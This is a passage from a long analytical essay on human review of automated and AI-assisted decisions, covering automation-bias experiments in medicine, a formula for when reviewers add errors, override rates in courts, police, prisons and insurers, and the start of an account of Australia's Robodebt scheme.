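
Rare errors are especially hard to catch. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Employers sometimes try to force attention by making operators keep a log, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An official can likewise initial 600 draft refusals without noticing what they say.

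Operators also gradually lose their skill at running a plant by hand when they only monitor it, yet they have to take over when something unusual goes wrong. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants were relying on skills their operators had learned in the old manual jobs, and that later generations would not have them. Similarly, a benefits official who once investigated claims knows what late wages look like in a tax record, but a successor who has only approved drafts may not. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

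Language models make it riskier to assume that nothing is wrong because a machine reported no problem. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) gave four models 64 written radiology cases, each describing a lung nodule and a second, dangerous finding, such as air trapped in the chest and pressing on the lungs. When asked for all significant findings, the models reported the second one almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, they reported it in only 8% to 53% of cases, depending on the model. A doctor who reads a thorough and accurate answer about the nodule has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

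One flagship model that Shin tested reliably reported such dangers, so the problem was not universal. He also found a partial remedy, which was to have a separate model check the first one's output. Given an open-ended instruction to look for omissions, the second model restored every missing finding in a test on 24 cases. It remains unclear what the doctor's review adds to this check.

### Doctors who see a wrong answer

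The best-known medical result from before language models comes from mammography. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists with different amounts of experience read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer (Physician's Weekly, 2023). The radiologists saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten were correct, but some of the next 40 were wrong.

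According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*, even the most experienced radiologists chose the right category for only 45.5% of mammograms when the AI suggested the wrong one, a fall of more than 36 percentage points. Moderately experienced radiologists did so for 24.8%.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an early randomised trial in which some physicians could use the language model GPT-4. *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews such trials, notes that access to the model did not significantly improve the physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 performed strongly by itself.

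*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025 that directly tested the effect of wrong advice. The 44 physicians recruited had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

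Physicians given the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. That figure is an average over all six cases, so if the flawed advice lowered scores only on the three cases with errors, it lowered them by about 28 points there. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the drop may have been larger among those who read the advice.

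The mammography figures and the Pakistani trial both compare results under wrong advice with results under right advice, so the difference combines the harm from wrong advice with the help from right advice. To separate the two effects, an experimenter needs to know what each doctor would have decided without advice.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. The physicians answered each question alone, then saw an AI assistant's answer with citations to medical sources and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the assistant's answers, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

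When these physicians had been right and the assistant was wrong, they kept their own answer 65% of the time, so they were not simply deferring to it. They kept their answer far more often when they thought that no citation supported the assistant's wrong answer (23 of 25 cases) than when they thought that at least one did (8 of 23). The numbers are small, and the wrong answers that seemed well supported may also have been harder to recognise as wrong. Still, a convincing citation seems to be a poor safeguard against a mistake that the assistant states confidently.

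### When review adds errors

Suppose the benefits software makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. An official reviews them all. She corrects 40% of the wrong decisions, which leaves 30, but she also wrongly reverses 3% of the 950 right ones, which adds 28 or 29 new errors. The agency ends up with 58 or 59 errors instead of 50, even though she left 97% of the right decisions alone.

Whether review helps depends on three numbers. Let *p* be the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *r* the share of right outputs that she wrongly reverses. After review, the error rate is

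*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*r*.

The first term is the errors she missed and the second is the errors she added. The total is lower than *p* only if

*p* · *c* > (1 − *p*) · *r*.

In the example, the left side is 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02 and the right side is 0.95 × 0.03 = 0.0285, so review does harm. Dividing both sides by *p* · *r* gives *c*/*r* > (1 − *p*)/*p*. With an error rate of 5%, the official must be more than 19 times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one for review to help, but she is only about 13 times as likely.

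Equivalently, review reduces errors only if more than half of the reviewer's reversals are correct. In the example, 20 out of 48 or 49 are. This version is easier to check, because an agency could investigate a random sample of reversals without first measuring how often the software is wrong.

As the machine improves, the reviewer has to leave more of its correct outputs unchanged. The table assumes she always corrects 40% of the machine's errors.

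| Machine's error rate | Errors in 1,000 decisions | Share of right decisions she can reverse before review does harm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 10% |
| 5% | 50 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 10 | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.04% |

In the last row, a single wrong reversal in 1,000 decisions would add more errors than the reviewer could expect to remove. She would also probably correct less than 40% of the errors, because they would be rarer and the remaining ones might be harder to spot.

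The formula treats all errors as equally bad, and they may not be. If a wrongful refusal does twice as much harm as a wrongful payment, and the official's 20 corrections all reverse wrongful refusals, those corrections count for 40. That is more than her 28 or 29 mistakes if they are all wrongful payments, so the review is worth having. The formula also assumes that there are only two possible outcomes, and that reversing a wrong one always makes it right.

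New evidence can change the result of a review more than extra care does. An official who reverses a refusal only after seeing a payslip will almost never overturn a correct refusal, so she can help even if she catches few errors.

The same calculation can be done with real decisions from the dermatology experiment. Going by the counts that Chanda and colleagues report, their assistant was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The physicians finished with the right answer in 31 of those 92, so *c* was about 34%. They finished with the wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions where the assistant was right, so *r* was about 10%. The physicians made 128 errors with the assistant's help, and would have made 92 if they had accepted all its answers.

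Without help the physicians had made 215 errors, so the assistant was useful to them, but they did not improve on its answers. Most of the 67 losses came from physicians who began with a wrong answer and kept it, which is the opposite of automation bias. The questions were also examination-style, whereas a physician with a patient in the room can look at the skin and ask about its history, as the official can ask for a payslip.

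### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

A reviewer can ignore good advice as well as follow bad advice. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes automation bias as competing with algorithm aversion, the tendency to give an algorithm too little weight. According to the paper, the type of task and the level of automation indicate which is more likely to dominate. The same person might show both, depending on whom the advice is about.

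In three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people follow an algorithm's advice more readily than a human expert's. Participants saw either an algorithm's or an expert's prediction about someone, along with other information that gave reason to doubt it. They followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert. In the second experiment, participants followed advice from either source more readily when it matched a stereotype about the person's group, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence.

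The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment did not show the selective adherence that members of the public had shown. They took part soon after a national scandal over childcare benefits, in which the authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. The two researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is a reasonable guess, but the experiment could not test it, so selective adherence remains a risk.

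The three experiments count against the idea that people defer to software simply because it is software. They also show why an agency should not measure only the average correction rate. Suppose an official corrects 60% of wrongful refusals for salaried clerks and 20% for seasonal workers. If both groups have the same number of wrongful refusals, she corrects 40% overall, but that average does not show that she corrects them three times as often for clerks as for seasonal workers.

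### What happens as the machines improve

Experiments differ too much in their tasks and participants for any one to settle the question. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper compares them using Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, so that accuracy in one experiment can be compared with speed in another.

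People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the machine's input, which is roughly the position of the official with a score on her screen.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54). In one experiment, the AI was 73% accurate at each of two tasks. People identified 81% of birds correctly on their own and 90% with the AI. At spotting fake hotel reviews, they were 55% accurate on their own and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good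 at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss among its studies from 2022 and 2023. The loss reappeared in *AutoAnalysis*, a newer analysis of experiments with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find papers and extract their results, and had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers by October 26, 2026. People again did better with AI than alone (*g* = 0.53), but the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

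Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a measurement of the AI alone, so the second figure is based on a small part of the evidence. The three researchers checked samples of the agents' work but describe those checks as small. They also warn that the experiments vary too widely for the average to predict results in any particular workplace.

The averages match what the formula predicts. When people are better than the machine, it makes many errors that they can recognise, but once it is better than they are, most of their disagreements with it are mistakes. An agency that keeps the same reviewer while its software improves should therefore expect her to start making decisions worse at some point, unless she has information the software lacks.

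How people and AI work together may matter as much as the skill of either. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people's scores rose by 16 to 24 percentage points when they worked with AI, and that they gained even on questions the AI could not solve alone. In a second set of data, where the AI only gave advice, people gained nothing on the questions it got wrong. Most official review resembles the second set, because the official receives a draft and either accepts it or does not. The involved interaction that Chiodo and colleagues favour is closer to the first.

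### Holding reviewers to account

Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that automation bias may decrease if users feel accountable for their own decisions. The best evidence for this is an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000. Students using an automated aid made fewer omission and commission errors when they expected to answer for the accuracy of their decisions or for their overall performance. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar result among 52 students who had to identify targets in a simulated battle. Students whose aid was 60% reliable made more errors than those whose aid was 80% reliable, but the difference disappeared when the students were accountable.

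Imposing accountability on other groups has worked less well. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that it made no significant difference to airline pilots' performance. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring experiment in which reminding people that they were responsible for the final decision did not help. Professionals may already feel as accountable as they are going to, and people can ignore a reminder without consequence. Students who expect someone to examine their accuracy have a more concrete reason to check the gauges.

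For an agency, that means investigating a sample of the official's approvals as well as her reversals. This takes staff time, and it works only if the investigators have better evidence than she had.

### Deciding first, and reading explanations

Another remedy is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in 2021 as one of several "cognitive forcing functions", designs that push people to think before they accept advice. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than ordinary explanations did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most.

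Reviewers can still defer to the machine's mistakes even when they decide before seeing its answer. All the physicians in the dermatology experiment decided first, and they still gave up correct answers. *AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians used AI as either a first or a second opinion. Both approaches improved their diagnoses compared with conventional resources, but the physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

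The main drawback is time. The benefits officials can read only 100 of their 600 weekly claims properly, so they could decide first on only one claim in six. That would still be useful if the agency chose those claims at random and used them to measure how often the officials and the software disagree.

Explanations take less time, but the evidence on whether they help is mixed. The 2024 meta-analysis found that they made no significant difference. The 2026 one found that people gained more from AI, compared with working alone, when it provided explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this comparison is exploratory and that the experiments also differed in other ways.

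Explanations help less when the advice is wrong. *AI Consilium* recounts a study in which Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians systematically biased AI recommendations. The recommendations made the clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect. Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations made physicians agree more often with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors.

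The formula helps to reconcile these results. A persuasive explanation makes a reviewer less likely to reverse the machine, whether the machine is right or wrong, so it lowers both *r* and *c*. If the machine is nearly always right, the drop in *r* matters more and total errors may fall. But the reviewer also catches a smaller share of the machine's mistakes, and so is less useful to anyone who keeps a reviewer for that purpose.

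### Warnings, traffic lights and planted errors

Skitka also tested training and working in pairs in a follow-up experiment with 144 students. Some flew alone and others with a partner, and half saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid. Neither the partner nor the prompt reduced errors. Students whose training described omission and commission errors followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training. Telling students that they must verify every instruction did not significantly help, and none of these measures reduced the number of events they missed when the aid gave no alert.

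That last result matters for an agency whose software flags suspicious claims, because training may teach an official to question the flags, but she will still tend to overlook suspicious claims that the software misses. Physicians in the Pakistani trial still followed wrong advice after 20 hours of AI training, although the trial had no untrained group to show whether they would have done worse without it.

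A newer trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a coloured traffic light that rated each recommendation. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

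This result is among the more promising because a traffic light takes seconds to read and directs attention to particular cases. But the researchers inserted the errors themselves, and other models may detect such errors more easily than mistakes they would have made too. If all three models missed the significance of late wages, the official would see a green light beside a wrongful refusal and would probably trust the draft more than if she had seen it alone.

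Planted errors, like the fictional threats in baggage screening, are meant to keep reviewers alert by making mistakes more frequent. Bainbridge advised against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because the operator would stop trusting it. Under the formula, an official who expects frequent errors may catch more of them but also reverse more correct decisions. The medical trials inserted errors to measure doctors' reliance on AI, so they don't show whether regular exposure to such errors improves review.

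Planting is more clearly useful as a measurement, provided the agency also plants drafts it has verified as correct and counts how many of those the official reverses. Each planted draft takes time she could have spent on a real claim, and the agency has to remove all the planted drafts before any letters go out.

Dividing the work between the official and the software may be a better use of her time than any of these. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, although the 2024 analysis found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance. At the benefits agency, the software could add up the income while the official telephoned employers about any empty month followed by a double payment. She would then supply a fact the software lacks, and would no longer have to judge from a tax record whether the software had read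 it correctly.

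## What reviewers do in courts, agencies and insurers

Unlike experimenters who plant errors, agencies seldom know which outputs a reviewer should have changed. They usually have only an override rate, the share of the machine's outputs that reviewers change, and sometimes a record of how long reviewers took. Reviewers in several European agencies change about one output in twenty or fewer, while some American judges and child-welfare staff depart from the software far more often.

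### Job centres, police stations and prisons

From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort jobseekers into three profiles, based on 24 pieces of data from registration and an interview. The profile determined what help a person could apply for, and people in the third profile, about 30% of the total, got little. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics indicate that clerks overrode the result in just under one case in 100. Most clerks lacked the time to consider results in detail, and they also feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

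The clerks rarely overrode the software, but not because they trusted it. In a government evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, found that clerks also worked around the system without openly correcting it, which the override rate did not capture. In the interview, the clerk had to match each person's main obstacle to finding work with one of 22 listed answers, and choosing a different answer could change the profile without recording an override.

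Spanish police use a system called VioGén to score the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner will suffer it again. The score determines her protection, which ranges from occasional discreet checks to an alarm button. Officers may raise the score, but AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* cites a 2014 study in which they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases. Officials still gave the same figure in *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times report carried by The Star.

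Since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women whom police had assessed with VioGén. The New York Times examined a judicial review of 98 of these killings and found that 55 of the women had been scored as negligible or low risk. That is a reason to investigate those 55 assessments, but it does not show how often officers should have raised a score. If most women who report violence get low scores, many of those killed will have had low scores even when the system predicts risk fairly well.

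Workload may explain some of the officers' agreement with the scores. The auditing company Eticas reported, in findings included in the AI Incident Database, that officers raise scores less often when they feel overworked. Workload would make no difference if officers kept scores only because the scores were right. According to a news report in the same database, Spain's interior ministry rejected the audit because it was based on 31 interviews, compared with more than five million risk assessments. The ministry had refused to give Eticas access to its data.

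Prisons in Catalonia use the RisCanvi tool to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. About 100 staff ("validators") decide whether the risk level fits the information their colleagues entered. An official says in AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* that validators agree with the tool in at least 95% of cases.

Such close agreement is surprising because the tool is often wrong. In official figures from 2014, it rated 43% of the prisoners who did not reoffend as medium or high risk. Two independent assessors who made errors that often would disagree much more than one time in 20. The validators are not independent, because they see the tool's result and the same interview data. The computer scientist Carlos Castillo Ocaranza reports that the tool is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient. If so,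 agreeing with the tool may do prisoners little harm, but validators who nearly always agree with it are probably adjusting their judgment to it, since experts would be harsher when judging alone. Desmarais (2024), however, reports that an Eticas audit found "substantial deficiencies" in the tool's reliability.

### Refusing a claim in 1.2 seconds

ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused 121,000 of them.

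Cigna's system, PXDX, compares each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna accepts it. If the patient's diagnosis is not on the list, the software marks the claim for refusal. Former employees said company doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said it took ten seconds to sign 50. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds, so Cigna needed the signature even if the doctor had nothing to decide.

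Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that because the review came after treatment, nobody lost care. It denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details. Nobody outside the company knows how many claims the system approved, or whether doctors ever removed a claim from a batch.

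PXDX made it worthwhile for Cigna to refuse small claims. Processing a refusal in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so the company had often found it cheaper to pay. In 2014, for example, it was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without looking at the file. Company officials estimated that adding the test to the list would produce more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per refusal, less than a proper review by a doctor could have cost.

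In July 2023, patients sued Cigna over PXDX in a federal court in California (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*), and in March 2025 the judge let part of the case proceed. A separate lawsuit in Minnesota concerns nH Predict, software that UnitedHealth allegedly used to stop paying early for care after a hospital stay. In February 2025, the judge there let the claims for breach of contract proceed and dismissed most of the others. Neither ruling decided whether the insurers had wrongly refused to pay.

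State legislatures have made their rules on physician review more specific. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to decide that care is not medically necessary, and requires that person to consider the patient's own clinical history. Since July 2026, Arizona's House Bill 2175 has required an insurer's medical director to review each denial on those grounds individually and exercise independent medical judgment. Neither law sets a minimum time per case, so a regulator who suspects that doctors are signing denials in batches still needs the insurer's records to check.

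### Judges who depart from the score

In the early 2000s, courts in Virginia began scoring people convicted of nonviolent felonies to keep many low-risk offenders out of jail and prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that fewer than half of the people whom the tool recommended for diversion received it. The score still affected sentencing. People who scored just low enough for a recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than people who narrowly missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

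Many of the judges' departures favoured young defendants. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them higher scores, but courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. After Virginia adopted the tool, young defendants' risk of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to that of older defendants. In a simulation in which judges followed every recommendation, the relative risk rose by 15 percentage points. In the version of their study published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac conclude that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened young people's sentences.

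So whether the judges were mistaken depends on what sentencing is for. A court that cares only about preventing crime should not discount the risk because a defendant is 19, but one that thinks young people are less culpable may have good reason to. In the courts where the score had the most influence, judges were also more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same score, which is harder to defend. An override rate does not separate leniency towards the young from racial bias.

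Bail is easier to study because judges have a narrower aim. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The judges had a legal duty to release most defendants while minimising the number who missed court or were arrested again. They overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases, rejecting about 12% of its recommendations to release and more than half of its recommendations to detain.

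To find out whether these overrides helped, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who freed 83% of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been arrested if the algorithm had freed the 83% it rated safest. Using the same rate keeps a lenient judge from being mistaken for one who predicts these outcomes poorly.

On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random. The remaining 10%, about six judges, did better. The two groups overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so no one could have identified the better judges from their override rates.

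The difference seems to come from how judges used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the more successful judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for serious violence while on release. Extra information can help a reviewer improve on a machine, but most of these judges used it badly.

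These results depend on an estimate, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The researchers relied on the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. Lenient judges release people whom stricter ones would detain, and what those people do helps researchers estimate how detained defendants would have behaved. Without that method, the data would have been consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

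### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a set of outputs known to be wrong, which records of real work rarely contain. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. From August 2016 they saw a risk score from 1 to 20, and if the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, they needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the software had shown incorrect scores for some families.

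In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga and two colleagues recalculated the software's scores. Staff investigated 66% of the reports the software flagged as mandatory, but only 57% of the flagged reports that a correct score would have left unflagged. Staff also noticed many scores that were too low. Among reports shown with scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the others.

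Later events supported these choices. When staff investigated reports in that range, social workers later offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. This is better evidence than the choices' agreement with the corrected score, which is only a prediction.

The staff still investigated more than half of the wrongly flagged reports, although some of those may have warranted investigation for other reasons. Outside the highest scores, they showed no clear tendency to correct scores that were too high.

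*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* suggests several reasons why the staff did as well as they did. They could hear the caller and look up the family's records, which still showed the correct history. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The software gave them a number without explaining it, which may have encouraged them to check the records. The study could not test these explanations or show whether staff hired later would do as well.

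### What an override rate can show

A low override rate is compatible with an accurate machine and with an idle reviewer. With *p* again as the machine's error rate, and *c* and *r* as the shares of its wrong and right outputs that the reviewer reverses, the override rate is

*p* · *c* + (1 − *p*) · *r*.

Very different values can add up to the same total. In this invented example, two offices each review 1,000 decisions. The reviewer in office A examines the files, and the reviewer in office B reverses one decision in 20 at random.

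| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions by the machine | 50 | 300 |
| Wrong decisions reversed | 45 | 15 |
| Right decisions reversed | 5 | 35 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Errors left after review | 10 | 320 |

The share of known errors that reviewers correct distinguishes the two offices, since it is 90% for A's reviewer and 5% for B's. An agency can measure this share by planting errors or by using a fault it discovers later, as in Allegheny County. To use a later discovery, it has to keep a record of what the software displayed at the time, because a corrected database will no longer show what the reviewer saw.

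Review times are most informative when they are very short. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so an average that low means that most files got no real review. A longer time proves much less, because a reviewer may leave a file open while doing something else, or read it carefully and still defer to the machine.

Appeals can reveal errors, but few people appeal. PBS reported that American insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021 and that customers appealed about 0.2% of them, or roughly 98,000. Cigna expected appeals against only 5% of PXDX refusals. According to ProPublica, the congresswoman Cathy McMorris Rodgers wrote in a letter to Cigna that about 80% of certain refusals were overturned. Those were refusals to approve treatment in advance, so the figure may not apply to PXDX.

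Even a reliable success rate for appeals would cover only the minority of refusals that patients appeal. If an insurer refuses 10,000 claims, 20 patients appeal and 16 win, at least 16 refusals were wrong. The other 9,980 patients may have had weaker cases, or equally good ones but paid the bill to avoid the trouble. To find out, someone would have to review a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed.

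The outcome of an appeal can also depend on who hears it. Cigna refused to pay for a customer's $350 vitamin D test, which had confirmed that he had a deficiency. The customer, himself a doctor, appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the customer's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read the file and found the test medically necessary. An auditor who counted only Cigna's internal appeal would have recorded the original refusal as correct.

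Later outcomes are another way to check a decision, but a refusal can prevent the outcome that would test it. A prisoner denied temporary release cannot show that he would have come back. Civio's *Spanish prisons use a 30-year-old algorithm to decide on temporary releases* (2025) describes a risk table that counts a lack of previous releases against a prisoner, so one refusal can make the next more likely. Reviewers who follow the table may never learn that it overstated his risk.

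### Why agreeing is easier

Laboratory studies of automation bias mostly explain deference to software by how people pay attention. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues that such research neglected the conditions in which staff work, and finds that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all affect how well staff can oversee software.

Workload is the simplest of these pressures. Cigna gave its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PXDX cases each had handled. A doctor who opened files would have fallen behind her colleagues, and the scorecard would not have shown whether her refusals were better founded. An employer that measures only speed discourages overrides even if it allows them.

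Reviewers are also under pressure to agree with the machine when they have to justify only disagreement. The Polish clerks who feared their supervisors felt this pressure. In the city where Angelova and colleagues studied bail, the officers who prepared reports for judges needed a supervisor's approval to recommend an override. They recommended one in about 8% of cases, nearly always to detain a defendant instead of releasing them.

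Blame may help explain why those recommendations went mostly one way. Judges in Virginia told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for the judge than locking up someone who would not have reoffended. People notice when a released defendant commits a crime, but nobody can tell whether a detained defendant would have committed one.

A recommendation to be lenient can therefore protect a judge. The economist Alex Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases and not in others. In marginal cases, lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright argues that the recommendation made a mistake less damaging to the judge, who could share the responsibility for it. Similarly, Virginia's risk tool for sex offenders could only recommend longer sentences, for people with high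 scores, yet sentences fell overall after the state introduced it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have given judges political cover to be lenient.

A judge may therefore follow a score without believing that it is more accurate than her own judgment. More training in how algorithms fail would do little to change that, because she is worried about what will happen to her if she overrides the score and is wrong. Following the score is not always bad for defendants, since some judges may have wanted to release more people but lacked the protection a score gives them.

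Making overrides harder does not always stop them. Staff in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's approval to ignore a mandatory flag, yet they declined to investigate about a third of the reports that carried one. Polish clerks changed fewer than one profile in 100. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the Polish one covers everyone profiled rather than only the highest-risk cases. But the American staff could check the score against records and had experience of deciding without it, while most of the Polish clerks lacked the time to consider whether the computer was right.

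## Where responsibility went in three benefit systems

An override rate shows what reviewers did, but not who wrote the rule they applied or who left them no time to question it. Investigators who could demand documents and sworn testimony have reconstructed those decisions for three benefit systems: Robodebt in Australia, MiDAS in Michigan and childcare benefit in the Netherlands. In each, a public agency wrongly pursued tens or hundreds of thousands of people for money.

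### How Robodebt turned a year's pay into a debt

For years, Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) compared the income that people on benefits had declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. Compliance officers examined about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches a year. They read the file, contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. The Royal Commission that later investigated the Robodebt scheme gives this account in its overview, which *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces.

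Robodebt began with pilots in 2015 and moved online in September 2016. The agency now showed the person her employer's income figure and told her to explain any difference on a website. If she simply confirmed the figure or did not reply, the software divided it evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given, often the whole financial year. It then recalculated her benefit for each fortnight and recorded any excess as a debt.

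Suppose a shop assistant earned $2,000 a fortnight from July to December, lost her job, and lived on benefit from January to June, correctly declaring no income. Her employer reported $26,000 for the year. Suppose also that the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200 in that fortnight.

| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight, July–December | $2,000 | $1,000 |
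| Income per fortnight, January–June | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight, January–June | $500 | $100 |
| Overpayment across 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,200 |

With the scheme's 10% penalty, she would owe $5,720, although the agency had paid her exactly what the law allowed. Australian law based the benefit on what a person actually earned each fortnight, so it supported her when she earned nothing.

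Averaging is sometimes appropriate. It would have helped the European claimant with the late wages, because she had worked steadily and only the payments were uneven, whereas the shop assistant's work itself was uneven. An employer's total for the year looks the same in both cases, so somebody has to check whether the work was uneven or only the payments. Compliance officers used to do that.

DHS now expected the person on benefit to find out instead. The demands went back about five years, but the agency's website had told people to keep payslips for six months, and some employers had closed. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people had made contact, so officials had reason to expect that most debts would be based on averaging. By late January 2017 the agency had raised averaged debts against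 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online scheme.

At that point DHS was sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files its officers used to review in a year. The savings depended on removing the officers from the process. The government had estimated that the whole package of welfare measures would save $1.7 billion over five years.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017) explained that the agency's calculation was the same as before, but the information used in it was "qualitatively different", because a compliance officer had previously taken part in every investigation. Ministers and officials insisted, less accurately, that nothing had changed in how the agency assessed income.

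### Five years of legal warnings

In late 2014, before the scheme existed, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, officials told ministers in a briefing that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, signed the briefing and agreed that officials should work on the necessary changes.

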